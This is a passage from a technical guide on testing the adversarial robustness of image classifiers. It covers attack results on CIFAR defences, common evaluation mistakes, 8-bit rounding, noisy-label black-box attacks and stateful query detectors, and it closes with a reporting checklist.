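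| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the averaged version | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more EOT and the margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a similar APGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The attack in the fourth row matters most to a tester with few queries. It uses about 500 gradients per image and no averaging, yet it removed about half of the accuracy that remained after AutoAttack. The later gains required up to 100 gradients per step.

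Zhang and colleagues had also made a mistake in an earlier version. Their attack ran in stages, and each stage measured its permitted change from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the final perturbations could be ten times too large. One of the defence's inventors found the error. The corrected attack saves its final images, and a separate program compares them with the original images and tests them on the original defence.

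### Faults that cheap attacks share

The ensemble-diversity defense looked robust only because the attack stopped too early. The original test ran ten steps of PGD and left accuracy at 48%, but 100 steps reduced it to 0%. Carlini and colleagues say that gradient attacks at a radius of 8/255 usually converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, though they cite one case that needed a million.

In 2021, Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular libraries returned the last point of a run instead of the best one. Against k-winners-take-all, the original attack found and then discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the images.

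Averaging distances over only an attack's successes can hide its failures. Suppose attack A finds distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on three images and fails on a fourth, while attack B finds the same three distances and 1.1 on the fourth. A's average is 0.3 and B's is 0.5, so A looks better even though it failed on an image where B succeeded. If a failure counts as an infinite distance, the median is 0.35 for both attacks, so failing no longer improves A's score.

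Adversarial examples found by tuning an attack on the test images are still valid, because the model misclassifies them. But the tuning makes the attack look more efficient than it is. An attack that tries 16 settings on each image, with 1,000 queries for each setting, uses 16,000 queries per image. Tuning also gives the attack an unfair advantage over rival attacks run with their default settings, and the chosen settings may do worse on new images.

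### Rounding to 8 bits

Most attacks treat colour values as real numbers, so saving the result as an ordinary image rounds each value to one of 256 levels. This erases any change smaller than half a level, or about 0.002 on a 0-to-1 scale. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) points out that a deployed image classifier accepts only these whole-number images, so an attack that succeeds on the real-valued model inside it may fail on the classifier itself.

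Rounding to 8-bit values seldom weakens fixed-radius ℓ∞ attacks much. A radius of 8/255 is exactly eight levels, so rounding leaves a perturbation at a corner of the ball unchanged. Rounding is more likely to undo smallest-perturbation attacks, because their changes are tiny and they stop just across the boundary. SuperDeepFool's median ℓ2 distance on an ordinary ImageNet network was 0.09. If that distance were spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, each would change by 0.06 of a level, and rounding would restore the original image. An 8-bit image at that distance can differ from the original in at most about 527 values. The 0.09 figure is still useful as a measure of the distance to the boundary, but it may not correspond to an image that can be saved in 8 bits.

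Several attacks take steps to prevent rounding from undoing their success. The Carlini–Wagner attack rounds at the end and, if the result is no longer adversarial, searches the neighbouring levels. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* counts successes only after this step. DDN rounds at every iteration, so later iterations can correct for its effects. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) adjusts the size of some steps so that the perturbation has the intended length after rounding. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to choose whether to round each value up or down.

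### When the labels are random

If each label is wrong with probability 0.05, the chance that all 12 queries of a bisection return the right label is 0.95¹², or 54%. Early errors do the most harm. Suppose the boundary is at distance 5 from the original image and the search starts with the interval from 0 to 40. The first query, at 20, should return a class other than the original. If it returns the original class by chance, the search moves to the outer half and ends near 20, four times too far away. If a query instead returns a different class by chance, the attack can end at a point that the model normally classifies correctly.

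Making each query three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to 0.7%. All 12 steps are then right 92% of the time, but the search takes 36 queries. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) measured the effect on HopSkipJumpAttack with an MNIST classifier. The table gives median perturbation sizes.

| Labels changed at random | HopSkipJumpAttack | With three votes | PopSkipJump |
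|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

PopSkipJump keeps a probability for each possible position of the boundary, queries where the answer should be most informative, and estimates the noise as it goes. With noisy labels, it used less than half as many queries as three-way voting. Noise affects the estimate of the boundary's normal less than it affects the bisection. Flipping 5% of labels between two classes shrinks the average signal by a tenth, which about 23% more probes can offset. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that several randomised defences gave almost no extra protection once the attack accounted for the noise.

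Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. If a model misclassifies an image on 2% of random draws, an attack that checks the label at each of 100 iterations has an 87% chance of seeing at least one error, even if its perturbation does nothing. Du and colleagues therefore save the final image and average the model's output over many fresh draws. When they re-tested an earlier attack on DiffPure with 50 draws per image, accuracy was 61.57%, compared with the 46.88% reported in the attack's original paper.

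### Defences that look for similar queries

Black-box attacks send many slightly different versions of one image, and some defences record queries to detect this. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes three kinds. One compares compressed versions of the queries from each account, and another, Blacklight, compares short fingerprints of the images. The third detects a series of queries on which the top two classes have nearly equal probabilities, since those inputs lie near the decision boundary. Honest users can trigger the first two, for example by submitting a series of stills from a security camera.

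The papers introducing three newer systems reported that no attack succeeded, even one designed to avoid detection. GWAD analyzes the pattern of changes between consecutive queries, QPA groups similar queries into graphs, and AdvQDet compares images by their content. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can defeat all three.

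AdvQDet also raised false alarms on a set of German traffic signs. It mistook 99.5% of the 80 km/h signs for repeats of an image from another class at one similarity threshold, and 72.6% at a stricter one. For stop signs, the figures were 16.4% and 0.5%. AdvQDet answers a suspected repeat with the earlier image's label, so these false alarms can give a sign the wrong label.

Ali and colleagues want future tests to measure false alarms, cover ℓ∞ as well as ℓ2, try several radii and repeated runs, and include an attack designed for the defence. They also found that adding random cropping to AdvQDet cut the success rate of their strongest attack from 75.5% to 49.0%. None of these detectors changes the classifier's decision boundary. A tester should first measure the classifier without the detector, because an attacker can make an adversarial example elsewhere and submit it without a run of queries.

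### A checklist

Carlini and colleagues warn that a test can satisfy every item on a list like this and still be wrong. When reporting a test:

- State the norm, the radius, the attack's access to the model, and whether it was targeted.
- Give all settings, explain how you chose them and on which images, and include the cost of tuning.
- Count forward and backward passes separately.
- Plot accuracy against radius until it reaches zero, and count failures in every average.
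- Combine attacks image by image, so that an image counts as robust only if all of them fail.
- Save the final images in 8-bit form and check their labels and distances with a separate program.
- For a randomised model, say how many draws you used in the attack and in the final check.
- Publish the code and the exact model.

When reading someone else's:

- Did the attack use the whole defence, including any clean-up step or randomness?
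- Does doubling the iterations change the result?
- Did any black-box attack break images that the gradient attack missed?
- Do the averages for different attacks cover the same images?
- Did rival attacks get the same tuning, and do their results match their original papers?
- Is the success threshold close to the usual radius?
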